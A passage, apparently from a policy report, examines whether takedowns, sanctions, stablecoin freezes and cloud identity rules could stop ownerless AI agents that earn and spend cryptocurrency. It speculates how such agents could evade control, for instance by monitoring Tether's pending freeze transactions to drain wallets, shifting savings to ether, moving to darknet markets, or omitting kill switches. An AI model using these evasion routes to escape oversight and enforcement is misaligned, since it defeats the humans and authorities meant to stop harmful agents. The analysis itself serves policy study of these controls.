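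Tracing companies disagree about how far Huione's business fell. Elliptic found that payments to Huione dropped almost to zero while those to Tudou rose to Huione's earlier level, according to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. TRM Labs, as relayed by Cryptonewz (2025), reported a drop of only 50 per cent for Huione but a 70-fold increase in Tudou's daily receipts. The companies may have counted different wallets. Business at Xinbi Guarantee, which Telegram had also banned, rose by 90 per cent. Schneier (2026), in *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market*, quotes a Wired report that Tudou and Xinbi were together handling close to $2 billion a month and that these markets as a whole were larger than ever.

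Tudou stopped trading through its public Telegram groups in January 2026, after handling about $12 billion. Days earlier, Cambodian and Chinese authorities had arrested Chen Zhi, head of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. They accuse him of running a vast investment fraud; the company denies wrongdoing. *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace Halts Telegram Transactions After Processing Over $12 Billion* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Elliptic thinks the timing suggests a connection. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson also said that Telegram was no longer acting against these markets and that about as many were operating as before. If so, the ban failed partly because Telegram did not repeat it when sellers moved to other Telegram channels.

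Elliptic expected Tudou's sellers to scatter across dozens of smaller markets. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops*, Robinson says this might make them harder to track at first, but investigators could follow their payments on the blockchain. Xinbi remained active in 2026, and USD 17.9 billion had passed through it by then (TRM Labs, *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*).

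### Which effects depend on fear

The newsletter agent does not need a darknet market while its business is legal. If an agreement banned the agent, it might sell subscriptions on such a market, where escrow and ratings would reassure customers who could not sue it. A police closure would then affect the agent differently than it would affect a human seller.

| Effect of a closure | Cause | Would it affect an ownerless agent? |
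|---|---|---|
| Sellers lose ratings and money in escrow | The market held them | Yes |
| Sellers leave markets that are still open | Fear of arrest | Probably not |
| Sellers abandon established names | Fear that police know who they are | Only if the name exposes a wallet or server |
| Customers stop buying | Fear of arrest or theft | Yes, if the customers are people |
| Police obtain records | They control the server | Yes, but the records may lead to no person |

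The seller in the earlier example gave up $10,000 of income to avoid prison. If an ownerless agent has $5,000 in its wallet and keeping its old name raises the risk of losing the money by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is only $500, so it would do better to keep the name. If the agent has a hidden owner, however, that owner can go to prison and may well shut it down in a panic.

Changes in what people sell also suggest that sellers fear punishment. Soska and Christin found that cannabis rose to as much as half of sales after major closures and thefts, perhaps because the penalties for selling it are milder. The mix of products took two to three months to return to normal. An agent would have no such reason to change its products, and it could open accounts on every market in advance. A population of agents might therefore recover faster than human dealers.

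Police could still secretly run a market to act against AI agents, but mainly to collect information. They would learn which wallets receive the agents' earnings and could ask a stablecoin issuer to freeze them. They could also frighten the agents' human customers, who would have to wonder whether the police were running the next market too. That fear would largely disappear if the customers were also AI agents.

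## What takedowns do to ransomware groups and botnets

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can open them without a secret key, which the criminals then sell to the victim. Many also copy the files first and promise to delete the copies if the victim pays. Like the prisoner in Schelling's kidnapping example, they cannot bind themselves to that promise, so they depend on a reputation for keeping it. Police can attack this reputation as well as the criminals' servers.

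### How the business works

The largest groups divide the work in a model called ransomware-as-a-service. Developers write the software and run a website for publishing stolen data. They license both to hackers called affiliates, who break into networks and carry out the attacks. Trend Micro, a security company, reports that the group LockBit took 20 per cent of each ransom and the affiliate kept the rest.

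Some affiliates buy access to a network from a specialist broker instead of breaking in themselves. The average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). The median ransom payment in 2025 was $59,556. On LockBit's terms, the developers would receive about $11,900 of this and the affiliate about $47,600, but the affiliate also has to cover the cost of attacks on victims who refuse to pay.

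The arrangement protects the developers, who never need to enter a victim's network or leave home. Many of them live in Russia, whose constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. Russia arrested suspected members of the group REvil in January 2022, after American requests, but it invaded Ukraine a few weeks later and cooperation largely ended. Foreign police can still arrest affiliates outside Russia, or developers who travel to a country willing to extradite them.

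### Operation Cronos

Trend Micro estimated that LockBit accounted for between a quarter and a third of all ransomware attacks in 2023. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) investigated the group covertly with the FBI and partners from nine other countries, and got into its network. LockBit's websites stopped working on 19 February 2024. They came back online that evening with a notice that the NCA now controlled them.

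The police took 28 servers from affiliates, along with Stealbit, LockBit's tool for copying victims' data. They also froze 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained more than 1,000 decryption keys, according to the World Economic Forum's *LockBit* (2024). Victims with a working key could recover their files without paying. Police arrested two suspects in Poland and Ukraine, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that two more were already in American custody. American prosecutors also brought new charges against two other men, both Russians whom the police could not arrest.

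The police then tried to damage the group's reputation. According to NetSec.news' *LockBit Ransomware Operation Disrupted by Law Enforcement; Decryptor Released*, affiliates who logged in to LockBit's control panel found a message saying that the authorities had all the information on its servers. This gave affiliates reason to fear arrest. The NCA also announced that LockBit had kept data from victims who had paid, which gave victims reason to doubt that paying would help.

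LockBit was back online at a new address within a week. In May 2024 the American, British and Australian governments named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as its leader and imposed sanctions on him, which made it legally risky for many victims to pay the group. The FBI offered victims 7,000 more keys in June, and police announced further arrests and seizures in October, according to the timeline in SOCRadar's *International Authorities Strike Blow Against LockBit Ransomware* (2024).

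LockBit was much less profitable after its return. TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024* reports Chainalysis' finding that payments to the group fell by 79 per cent in the second half of 2024. The security company Malwarebytes found that LockBit carried out more attacks than before, although its share of all attacks fell from 26 to 20 per cent. LockBit was evidently able to replace its servers, but victims seem to have become less willing to pay. The sanctions, the released keys and the damage to its reputation could all have contributed to this, but nobody has separated their effects.

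### Hive, Conti and ALPHV

The FBI entered the network of Hive, a large ransomware group, in July 2022 and spent seven months secretly giving victims decryption keys. The FBI says this saved them $130 million in ransom demands. In January 2023, it seized Hive's servers with German and Dutch police. Hive did not return under that name, but another group, Hunters International, acquired its code.

Conti broke up without a police operation. After it declared its support for the invasion of Ukraine, somebody published its internal messages. The group abandoned its name a few months later, in May 2022, and its members continued working in smaller groups.

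The FBI seized ALPHV's website in December 2023 and offered a decryption tool to more than 500 victims. ALPHV responded by letting affiliates attack hospitals, which it had forbidden. In February 2024 an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, and the company paid $22 million. ALPHV's leaders kept the affiliate's share, posted a fake police notice and disappeared. The takedown may have made the group more dangerous for a while, because leaders who expect their business to end soon have less reason to protect its reputation.

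All three names disappeared, but most of the people behind them remained free. An expert at Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware groups, told Chainalysis that lone attackers became more common after LockBit and ALPHV collapsed. She said that, unlike after earlier takedowns, no single group took over the market (quoted in TechInformed).

### Why ransom payments fell

Chainalysis also publishes yearly estimates of ransom payments, which it usually revises upwards like its other totals.

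| Year | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | $983 million |
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | Perhaps $900 million or more |

The 2021 figure is calculated from the $416 million drop in 2022 reported in IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*. The first estimate for 2022 is calculated from its later upward revision of 24 per cent, reported in ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

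Revisions to the estimates change the apparent trend. The widely reported 35 per cent fall in payments in 2024 compares the first estimate for 2024 with a revised one for 2023. Revised figures for both years show a fall of 29 per cent. The reported 8 per cent fall in 2025 also compares a first estimate with a revised one, whereas first estimates for both years show a rise of about 1 per cent. TRM Labs' separate estimate, reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026), also shows payments holding steady in 2025, at around $850 million.

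Takedowns probably explain part of the fall in ransom payments in 2024, but LockBit's losses account for little of it. American authorities first put the group's total ransoms at over $120 million in four years, a figure the law firm Hogan Lovells repeats. They raised this to at least $500 million, or roughly $120 million a year, in the charges against Khoroshev. At that rate, losing 79 per cent of half a year's income would cost LockBit about $47 million, an eighth of the $358 million fall in total payments. The disappearance of ALPHV must have added to the fall, and fear among affiliates of other groups may have too.

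The timing does not establish whether takedowns reduced ransom payments. CyberScoop reports that payments rose slightly in the first half of 2024 and slowed by about 35 per cent only after July, five months after Cronos. Payments also fell by 42 per cent in 2022, before the police closed any of these groups, and more than recovered the next year. The FBI's secret help to Hive's victims may explain some of the 2022 fall, but the war in Ukraine, which divided groups with members on both sides, probably explains more.

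In 2025, refusal to pay seems to have mattered more than takedowns. The number of victims that groups claimed on their websites rose by 50 per cent to a record, while payments hardly changed. If police pressure had been the main restraint, attacks should have fallen. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that 28 per cent of victims paid, and lists better responses to attacks, pressure from regulators and distrust of criminals' promises among the reasons. Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, also credits better backups and software that detects intruders early.

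The size of the change is less certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the share of victims who paid fell from 63 per cent in 2024 to 29 per cent in 2025. With 50 per cent more victims, that would mean about 31 per cent fewer payers. But the magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 35% as Victims Resist Demands* reports that at Kivu Consulting, another company that assists victims, the share of negotiations ending in a decision to pay was already only around 30 per cent. In a January 2025 survey, 51 per cent of victims had paid. Arete adds that some groups list old victims again or copy them from rivals, which makes attacks look more common and payment rarer.

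The median ransom payment nearly quintupled in 2025, from $12,738, and sources disagree about why. The Record attributes the rise to a focus on larger victims, whereas the founder of eCrime.ch, which counts claimed attacks, sees more attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* suggests that victims pay more in the hope that the criminals will delete their data. Takedowns and refusals to pay also reinforce each other, because the NCA's discovery on LockBit's servers gave victims evidence that criminals often keep the data after being paid.

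### Botnets

A botnet is the nearest precedent for an AI agent that copies itself. Its software spreads to thousands or millions of computers, usually without their owners noticing. Police seize the servers that send out orders, or redirect the infected computers to a server of their own, a technique called sinkholing. They rarely try to clean every machine, so the software remains but receives no orders from the criminals.

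*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples of malware remaining on devices long after a takedown. Millions of machines were still infected with Conficker years after it was sinkholed, despite a large clean-up effort. Many routers still carried VPNFilter two years after the authorities disrupted it.

Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers, shows that even a successful removal can be temporary. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its control servers. Police used the servers to send infected computers an update that deleted Emotet on 25 April. But enough of the operators and their business partners remained to start again. In November 2021, TrickBot, another botnet that had survived a takedown in 2020, installed a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled.

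Both methods work only on software that takes orders from a server. A self-supporting agent on a rented machine chooses its own next action, so cutting off outside orders would not stop it, and it would delete itself on command only if somebody had built in that function. But such an agent has to keep paying rent, whereas a botnet uses infected computers for free. Conficker could therefore survive for years without earning anything.

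#### Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, Operation Endgame has targeted the software that criminals use to get into computers and install other programs, including ransomware. It aims to disrupt many ransomware groups by targeting a few suppliers. Police in several countries took down more than 100 servers in the first round, about 300 in May 2025 and more than 1,000 in November 2025. Some targets, including TrickBot and Bumblebee, appeared in both of the first two rounds, so the first had not removed them for good.

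Chainalysis thinks such operations raise criminals' costs, but admits that they have not drastically reduced the number of attacks. There is also little sign of a shortage in the market for access to victims' networks. According to the company Darkweb IQ, private offers rose from 725 in May 2025 to 1,127 in June, just after the second round, then fell to 460 in November and recovered to 675 by January 2026. If Endgame had made access scarce, the price of access should have risen, but the average fell by more than two-thirds between early 2023 and early 2026. It might have fallen further without the operation, because automation was making break-ins cheaper at the same time.

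### Attack-for-hire services

The best measurements of what takedowns achieve come from booters, a much less serious crime than ransomware. Booters are websites that charge perhaps $10 to $20 a month to flood chosen targets with internet traffic until they stop working. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Researchers can count the attacks with honeypots, decoy machines that attackers mistake for useful ones.

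Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, modelled how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given the upward trend and the time of year. They then looked for periods when attacks fell well below that level. Vu and colleagues used a similar model for two later waves of closures and compared four sets of data.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
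|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing in the Mirai botnet case and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most 6 weeks |
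| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear fall | – |

Even the longest drop in the table amounted to less than 8 per cent of a year's attacks. The figures are also uncertain. Collier and colleagues found the drops first and then matched them with events in the news, so some matches may be coincidences. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) also found only a temporary reduction after the 2018 seizures, which according to Collier and colleagues was smaller than the one they found. Attacks also often fall around Christmas. Vu and colleagues found a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, in two of their four datasets, so they treat their estimate of the effect of the December 2022 seizures as an upper bound.

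Of the 48 booters hit by these seizures, 23 never came back, and half of the other 25 were online again within 19 hours. Police struck 11 booters in May 2023, and all of them returned. Nine had been through the first wave, and these typically had a site running again within an hour of registering a new address. The less committed operators had quit after the first wave, and the rest had learned to prepare. The takedown rate in a first round may therefore be a poor guide to later rounds, and the same would probably be true for a population of agents.

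The booters that came back drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors to their new sites than to their old ones, even though the addresses looked almost the same. Total attacks still recovered, because new small booters replaced the lost attacks. The two largest booters had survived both waves but didn't grow much.

### What repeated pressure achieves and costs

Repeated pressure can keep a particular group small. LockBit lost most of its income and the seized booters lost most of their visitors, although both were back online within days. Keeping a whole trade small is much harder, because customers and affiliates move to competitors. For an agreement that limits delegation, the combined market share of the groups outside it matters more than the size of any one group.

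Splitting a criminal trade into smaller groups can still make it less effective. Chainalysis mentions VolkLocker, a new ransomware program with a flaw that let some victims recover their files for free. But small groups are harder to track, and TRM Labs counted 93 new ransomware variants in one year.

The larger operations took far longer to prepare than their targets took to return. TechTarget's *Operation Cronos dismantles LockBit ransomware gang* calls Cronos a "monthslong effort", and *More details about Operation Cronos that disrupted Lockbit operation* (Paganini, 2024) reports that it involved agencies from 11 countries. LockBit returned in about a week. The FBI spent seven months inside Hive's network before shutting it down. For the booter seizures of December 2022, American, British and Dutch police worked with researchers who tested every active site and ranked the largest each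 week. Those seizures came four years after the last comparable operation, and the second wave followed within five months.

Cooperation is easiest when the target uses companies in the investigators' own country. In the first wave of booter takedowns, 88 per cent of the seized addresses were registered with American companies, which helped to suspend them. The share fell to 69 per cent in the second wave. The number of addresses is small, but the drop suggests that operators were already moving to places where the FBI would need foreign help.

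Arrests abroad do less to protect countries that refuse to extradite. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks on American and several European targets fell, but attacks on Russian targets did not change significantly. Collier and colleagues think this fits Russia's approach to extradition, assuming that attackers mostly choose targets in their own country.

The cheapest measure targeted customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for at least six months, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. Growth resumed after the campaign ended. This is the closest either study comes to a controlled comparison, since only people in Britain saw the advertisements. A similar warning could reach an ownerless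 agent's customers without anybody finding the agent, but customers who read its harmless newsletter would have less reason to heed the warning than teenagers who had just learned that they were committing a crime.

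## Controls on money

Police cannot arrest an ownerless agent, but they may be able to stop it from paying its bills, depending on the companies that handle its money.

### The path of a payment

Suppose a reader subscribes to the newsletter agent for $5 a month. She buys $5 of the stablecoin USDC at an exchange, a company that swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency, and sends it to the agent's wallet through an x402 facilitator. The agent pays its hosting company from the same wallet. The hosting company then sells the coins for dollars to pay for electricity.

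| Who handles the money | What they can do | How the agent could respond |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's exchange | Refuse to send coins to the agent's address | Use a new address, or sell to readers who already hold coins |
| The facilitator | Refuse to process the payment | Use another facilitator, or check payments itself |
| The stablecoin's issuer | Freeze the coins in the agent's wallet | Keep its savings in bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer |
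| The hosting company | Refuse the payment or close the account | Find another host that accepts cryptocurrency |
| The hosting company's exchange or bank | Refuse money that came from the agent | Find a host that uses a different exchange or bank |

Only the issuer can freeze money already in the agent's wallet. The others can refuse the next payment, which is enough if the agent has no alternative.

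### Who has to ask for a name

Banks and most exchanges have to identify their customers before serving them. The "travel rule" also requires a company sending money for a customer to give the receiving company the names of the payer and the recipient. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, extended this rule to cryptocurrency companies in 2019. The rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more in the United States and, since December 2024, to cryptocurrency transfers of any size in the European Union.

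The travel rule works only if a company handles the transfer between the two wallets. Someone who keeps coins in a private wallet can pay the agent directly, and nobody has to record a name. If she pays from a European exchange, the exchange must ask who the recipient is, but it has few ways to check her answer. If she says a private wallet is her own and moves more than €1,000 to or from it, however, the exchange must verify that she controls it.

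Neither American nor EU law has special rules for wallets run by AI agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes American guidance from 2013 that treats "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. An agent that collects subscriptions and pays its own bills looks like a user under this guidance. An agent that swapped coins for customers would look like an exchanger and would need to register, but an ownerless agent has nobody to register it.

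The GENIUS Act, an American stablecoin law from July 2025, takes effect by January 2027 at the latest. It will require issuers to have a programme against money laundering and the technical ability to freeze or destroy coins when lawfully ordered to. The EU also licenses issuers and exchanges, and from July 2027 its exchanges may not keep anonymous accounts or handle coins designed to hide transactions. A program can still hold the key to a private wallet under both sets of rules, so the law affects the agent mainly through the companies it deals with.

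Licensed exchanges can be very useful to an investigator who suspects that an agent has a hidden owner. Somebody has to put the first coins into an agent's wallet, and if they came from an exchange, the exchange probably has a name on file. *The Tether Freeze Regime*, an analysis by Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, found that most of the money in wallets that Tether later froze had started at a licensed exchange. Six wallets that the exchange Binance uses for customer withdrawals had each funded about 1,400 of the frozen wallets. This is not evidence of wrongdoing by Binance, which could not have known what its customers would do.

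### How much issuers freeze

Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, can freeze any address so that it cannot send USDT, and can then destroy the balance. Bitquery counted every use of these powers on the Ethereum and Tron blockchains from November 2017 to 12 August 2026. Tether had frozen 11,045 addresses, which held $5.85 billion at the time, and had destroyed $1.43 billion of this. It froze addresses 715 times in 2023 and 4,166 times in 2025.

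Circle, which issues USDC, freezes addresses much less often than Tether. On Ethereum it had blocked 808, compared with Tether's 3,068. Agents that sell through x402 are paid mostly in USDC, so they depend mainly on Circle.

Tether reliably freezes addresses that a government names. Bitquery checked 180 Ethereum and Tron addresses on the American sanctions list, and all of them were frozen. Other addresses were harder to find, and much of the money had usually left them before Tether acted. The table shows how much of the money ever received by frozen addresses had left before the freeze.

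| Time from first payment received to freeze | Already gone, Ethereum | Already gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41% | 72% |
| 8 to 30 days | 72% | 82% |
| 31 to 180 days | 72% | 95% |
| More than 180 days | 88% | 99% |

Tether makes most of its freezes late. In 2026, only about a fifth came within a week of the first payment. The figures do not quite support Bitquery's conclusion that Tether's success depends almost entirely on speed. The share of money gone from an address would rise with time even if its owner never suspected an investigation, because the owner would have had longer to spend it. A few very large addresses also dominate the totals, while the median frozen address on Ethereum had lost nothing.

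For an agent, the amount of money a freeze catches matters less than when the next bill is due. If the newsletter agent takes in and spends $30 a month, after a year almost everything it received has gone to its suppliers. A freeze at that point might catch only $20, a near-total failure by Bitquery's measure, but the agent could not pay its next bill from that wallet and would stop unless it had savings elsewhere.

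An AI agent's paying readers might not notice at first that its address has been frozen, because the address can still receive coins and their wallets show an ordinary successful transfer. Nearly three in ten frozen addresses kept receiving money, $918 million in all.

#### The gap before a freeze

A freeze can also give advance warning. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals*, a report by a company that screens cryptocurrency payments, found a delay between the transaction that starts a freeze and the one that enforces it. In one case it lasted 44 minutes. Anyone watching the blockchain can see the first transaction and move the money before the second. (Bitquery writes that a single key controls freezes and that the code requires no further approval. Both accounts could be right if Tether needs several signatures to use that key's powers.)

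According to Newsio's *Tether blacklist delay allowed 78M in illicit USDT transfers* (2025), wallet owners withdrew $28.5 million on Ethereum and $49.6 million on Tron during blacklisting delays. On Tron, 170 of 3,480 wallets, about 5 per cent, made such withdrawals. Tether replied that the losses should be compared with the more than $2.7 billion it had blocked. By that comparison they are small, about 3 per cent.

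But the figure is low partly because few people watch for a freeze. An AI agent could check every new transaction and empty its wallet within seconds. Its developer would have to write that check only once, and every copy could use it. If the delay still exists, it would help a population of agents much more than it has helped human criminals. Tether could remove the advantage by collecting approvals privately before it publishes anything.

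#### Mistaken freezes

Acting faster on weaker evidence would probably produce more mistakes. By August 2026 Tether had released 1,303 of the addresses it had frozen, or about 12 per cent. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* gives a figure of 3.6 per cent. The figures may differ because they cover different periods, as releases on Tron rose sharply in 2026.

Bitquery believes that Tether had frozen almost all the released addresses by mistake, because labelling companies had flagged only four of them as illicit. But the same companies had flagged only about 5 per cent of the addresses that remained frozen, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence of innocence. Some releases were presumably corrections, but they were slow. The median wait was 49 days on Tron and 386 days on Ethereum. A company could borrow money and hire a lawyer in the meantime, but an ownerless agent with all its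 savings in USDT would have been unable to pay its server bills.

### Garantex and Grinex

Freezing an exchange's coins can close the exchange without ending its business. Garantex, a Russian exchange, kept trading after the United States sanctioned it in April 2022. In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized its web addresses and servers, and Tether froze about $28 million in Garantex's wallets. Garantex then suspended its services.

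American prosecutors said that Garantex had processed at least $96 billion since April 2019. That averages roughly $44 million a day, more than the frozen coins were worth. Within weeks, a new exchange called Grinex was serving Garantex's customers. Some customers recovered their balances there in A7A5, a token pegged to the rouble. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Grinex in August 2025 and said that Garantex employees had created it.

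The move to A7A5 may matter more than the new name. Garantex's customers had lost access to their money because Tether cooperates with American authorities. A7A5's backers are themselves under American sanctions, so the authorities cannot expect the same cooperation from them. This attempt to find a stablecoin beyond American reach was large, as A7A5 made up nearly half of TRM Labs' total for illicit cryptocurrency in 2025.

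An agent could do the same, but it would need suppliers who accept the token. A Russian importer can pay other Russian companies in A7A5, but the newsletter agent would have to find a hosting company that accepts a rouble token, or an exchange that would swap it for something its current host accepts.

### Tornado Cash

When nobody controls the software, sanctions face a legal problem as well as a practical one. The closest test so far concerns Tornado Cash, a mixer (a service that hides the link between the wallets that send and receive coins).

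Judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, explains how a cryptocurrency mixer works. A user deposits 100 ether in a smart contract that accepts only deposits of that size, and receives a secret code that she can later use to withdraw 100 ether to a new wallet. If she is the only depositor, anyone can link the two wallets. If there are five depositors, an observer has to guess, and with thousands the guess is almost useless.

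The withdrawal costs a transaction fee, and sending ether to the new wallet to pay that fee would reveal the link. Third parties called relayers therefore pay the fee and keep part of the withdrawal.

Roman Storm and the other developers of Tornado Cash put it on Ethereum in 2019. At first they could change the contracts that hold the deposits. They gave up this power in 2020 through a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. At least 20 of the contracts then became permanent, and no one could alter or remove them. This was the kind of launch-and-detach that Qu and colleagues describe, but with fixed software instead of an AI agent. Holders of a token called TORN could still vote on some optional features, but not on these contracts.

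#### The sanctions and the ruling

On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, put the Tornado Cash website and 37 of its contracts on its sanctions list. In November it replaced this listing with one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses. Levin, McDonald and colleagues write in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that OFAC alleged criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea.

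Six users with ordinary reasons for wanting privacy sued. One had donated to Ukraine and feared retaliation from Russian hackers, and another had learned that somebody had linked his cryptocurrency to his home address. A district court in Texas ruled for the Treasury, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling on 26 November 2024.

The main sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The court held that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others from using it. Nobody can stop others from using the unchangeable contracts, so they are not property.

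The Treasury pointed out that its own regulations count contracts and services as property. The appeal court replied that a contract needs two parties, whereas a user of Tornado Cash deals only with code, and that a service requires human effort. The district court had compared Tornado Cash's smart contracts to vending machines. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) summarises the appeal court's answer that a vending machine, unlike the smart contracts, has an owner.

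The court also observed that the software kept working despite the sanctions, and that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. It accepted that the government had good reason to worry about money laundering but left it to Congress to change the 1977 law.

The Treasury did not appeal. It removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the district court, and cited "novel legal and policy issues" in its public explanation. It then argued that the case was moot. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* reports that the users objected because they wanted a judgment that would prevent OFAC from sanctioning Tornado Cash again. The district court granted that judgment in April 2025. One of the developers, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially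 Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

#### What the ruling means for agents

The ruling covers only software that nobody can change. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many online organisations keep some control over their software, so the ruling probably wouldn't cover them. The ruling could therefore reward developers for giving up control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that organisations that make their smart contracts upgradeable, as some legislation requires, may expose those contracts to sanctions.

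An agent that nobody can update, running in a secure enclave, is much like the Tornado Cash contracts, but it also needs a machine. The machine's owner can stop everyone from using the agent by switching the machine off, which no one can do to a contract on Ethereum. A court might well consider this difference relevant.

The coins in the agent's wallet are easier to classify as property. However, the law also requires that a foreign country or national have an interest in them, and it may be hard to identify such a party if the agent is ownerless. The Fifth Circuit did not decide what counts as an interest. It also did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list, so the Treasury might still try to list an agent as an entity.

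If the legal obstacle disappeared, sanctions would probably hurt an agent more than they hurt Tornado Cash. Users pay a fee each time they use the mixer, and Ethereum's operators keep it running without charging anyone for upkeep. But an agent has to pay for a server and a model, and most American suppliers would refuse its money once its address was on the sanctions list.

#### The prosecution of Roman Storm

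The authorities can also prosecute a developer, which is straightforward when a mixer has an operator. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeal court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, after finding the evidence linking him to it reliable enough.

Storm's case is harder because he had helped give up control of the central contracts. Prosecutors accused him of conspiring to launder money, transmit money without a licence and violate sanctions. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports their claim that he kept operating Tornado Cash after the 2022 sanctions. Storm argues that he wrote open-source code and did not control what others did with it.

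In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of the money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, and the remaining charges up to 40. Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him, and she heard arguments in April 2026. His lawyers cited a Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music using its service. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), Failla had not ruled by late August and had set the retrial for 26 April 2027.

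A developer who releases an agent cannot yet know whether giving up control will protect him from prosecution. If the conviction stands, prosecutors may be able to charge the creator of software that OFAC cannot sanction. The DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for developers, argues that the government could then prosecute anyone whose code other people misuse. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that members of both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from such prosecutions. If that protection is broad, the authorities could be unable to prosecute the creator of software that the Fifth Circuit's ruling already prevents them from sanctioning.

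### Whether harm done with cryptocurrency is harder to stop

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency makes some harms by AI agents different in kind from those an agent could cause with a bank account. A bank can block a payment, freeze an account and often reverse a mistake. In their example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. The contract would keep attracting victims even after police arrested the owner and switched off the agent.

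The main objection is that agents mostly use money that somebody can freeze, on public ledgers. Marino and Juels accept that exchanges, companies that hold keys for customers, and stablecoin issuers can intervene. But they add that an agent could learn to choose exchanges and stablecoins with lax checks, or use a mixer.

The objection is convincing for the newsletter agent, which earns stablecoins and spends them on a known supplier. It applies much less to the pyramid scheme's victims if the contract takes ether. When an attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 in ether in March 2025, nobody at Ethereum could reverse the payment. If the payment had been in a stablecoin, an issuer that acted quickly could have frozen the thief's coins, destroyed them and issued new ones to the victim.

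An agent can limit its losses from a freeze by holding less in stablecoins, but its other holdings may fall in value. Suppose the one-processor agent that costs $64 a day to run has a reserve of 30 days' costs, or $1,920. If it holds three days' costs in USDC and the rest in ether, it loses only $192 in a freeze. But if ether falls by a third, the agent loses $576, or nine days of computing. An agent with a large reserve can tolerate this risk, while one that barely breaks even may be safer holding stablecoins and risking a freeze.

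Marino and Juels recommend testing models for their skill with blockchains before release, adapting fraud-detection systems to recognise agents, and developing kill switches for the contracts that agents publish. Whoever held a kill switch would have some control over the contract, and under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning a contract that somebody controls may be property that OFAC can block. An agent's developer who wanted to avoid sanctions would therefore have a reason to leave the switch out, so governments would probably have to require the companies that supply agents with wallets and publishing tools to provide one.

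## Controls on computing, hosting and identity

An agent can move its funds out of a stablecoin issuer's reach, but it still has to run on a computer that somebody owns. Governments could require the owners of these computers to identify their customers, as banks do. So far, governments have written such rules to address foreign hackers and Chinese companies.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

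In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a "Customer Identification Program" that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep an account (Justia, 2024). Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the companies would also be responsible for compliance by foreign firms that resell their services.

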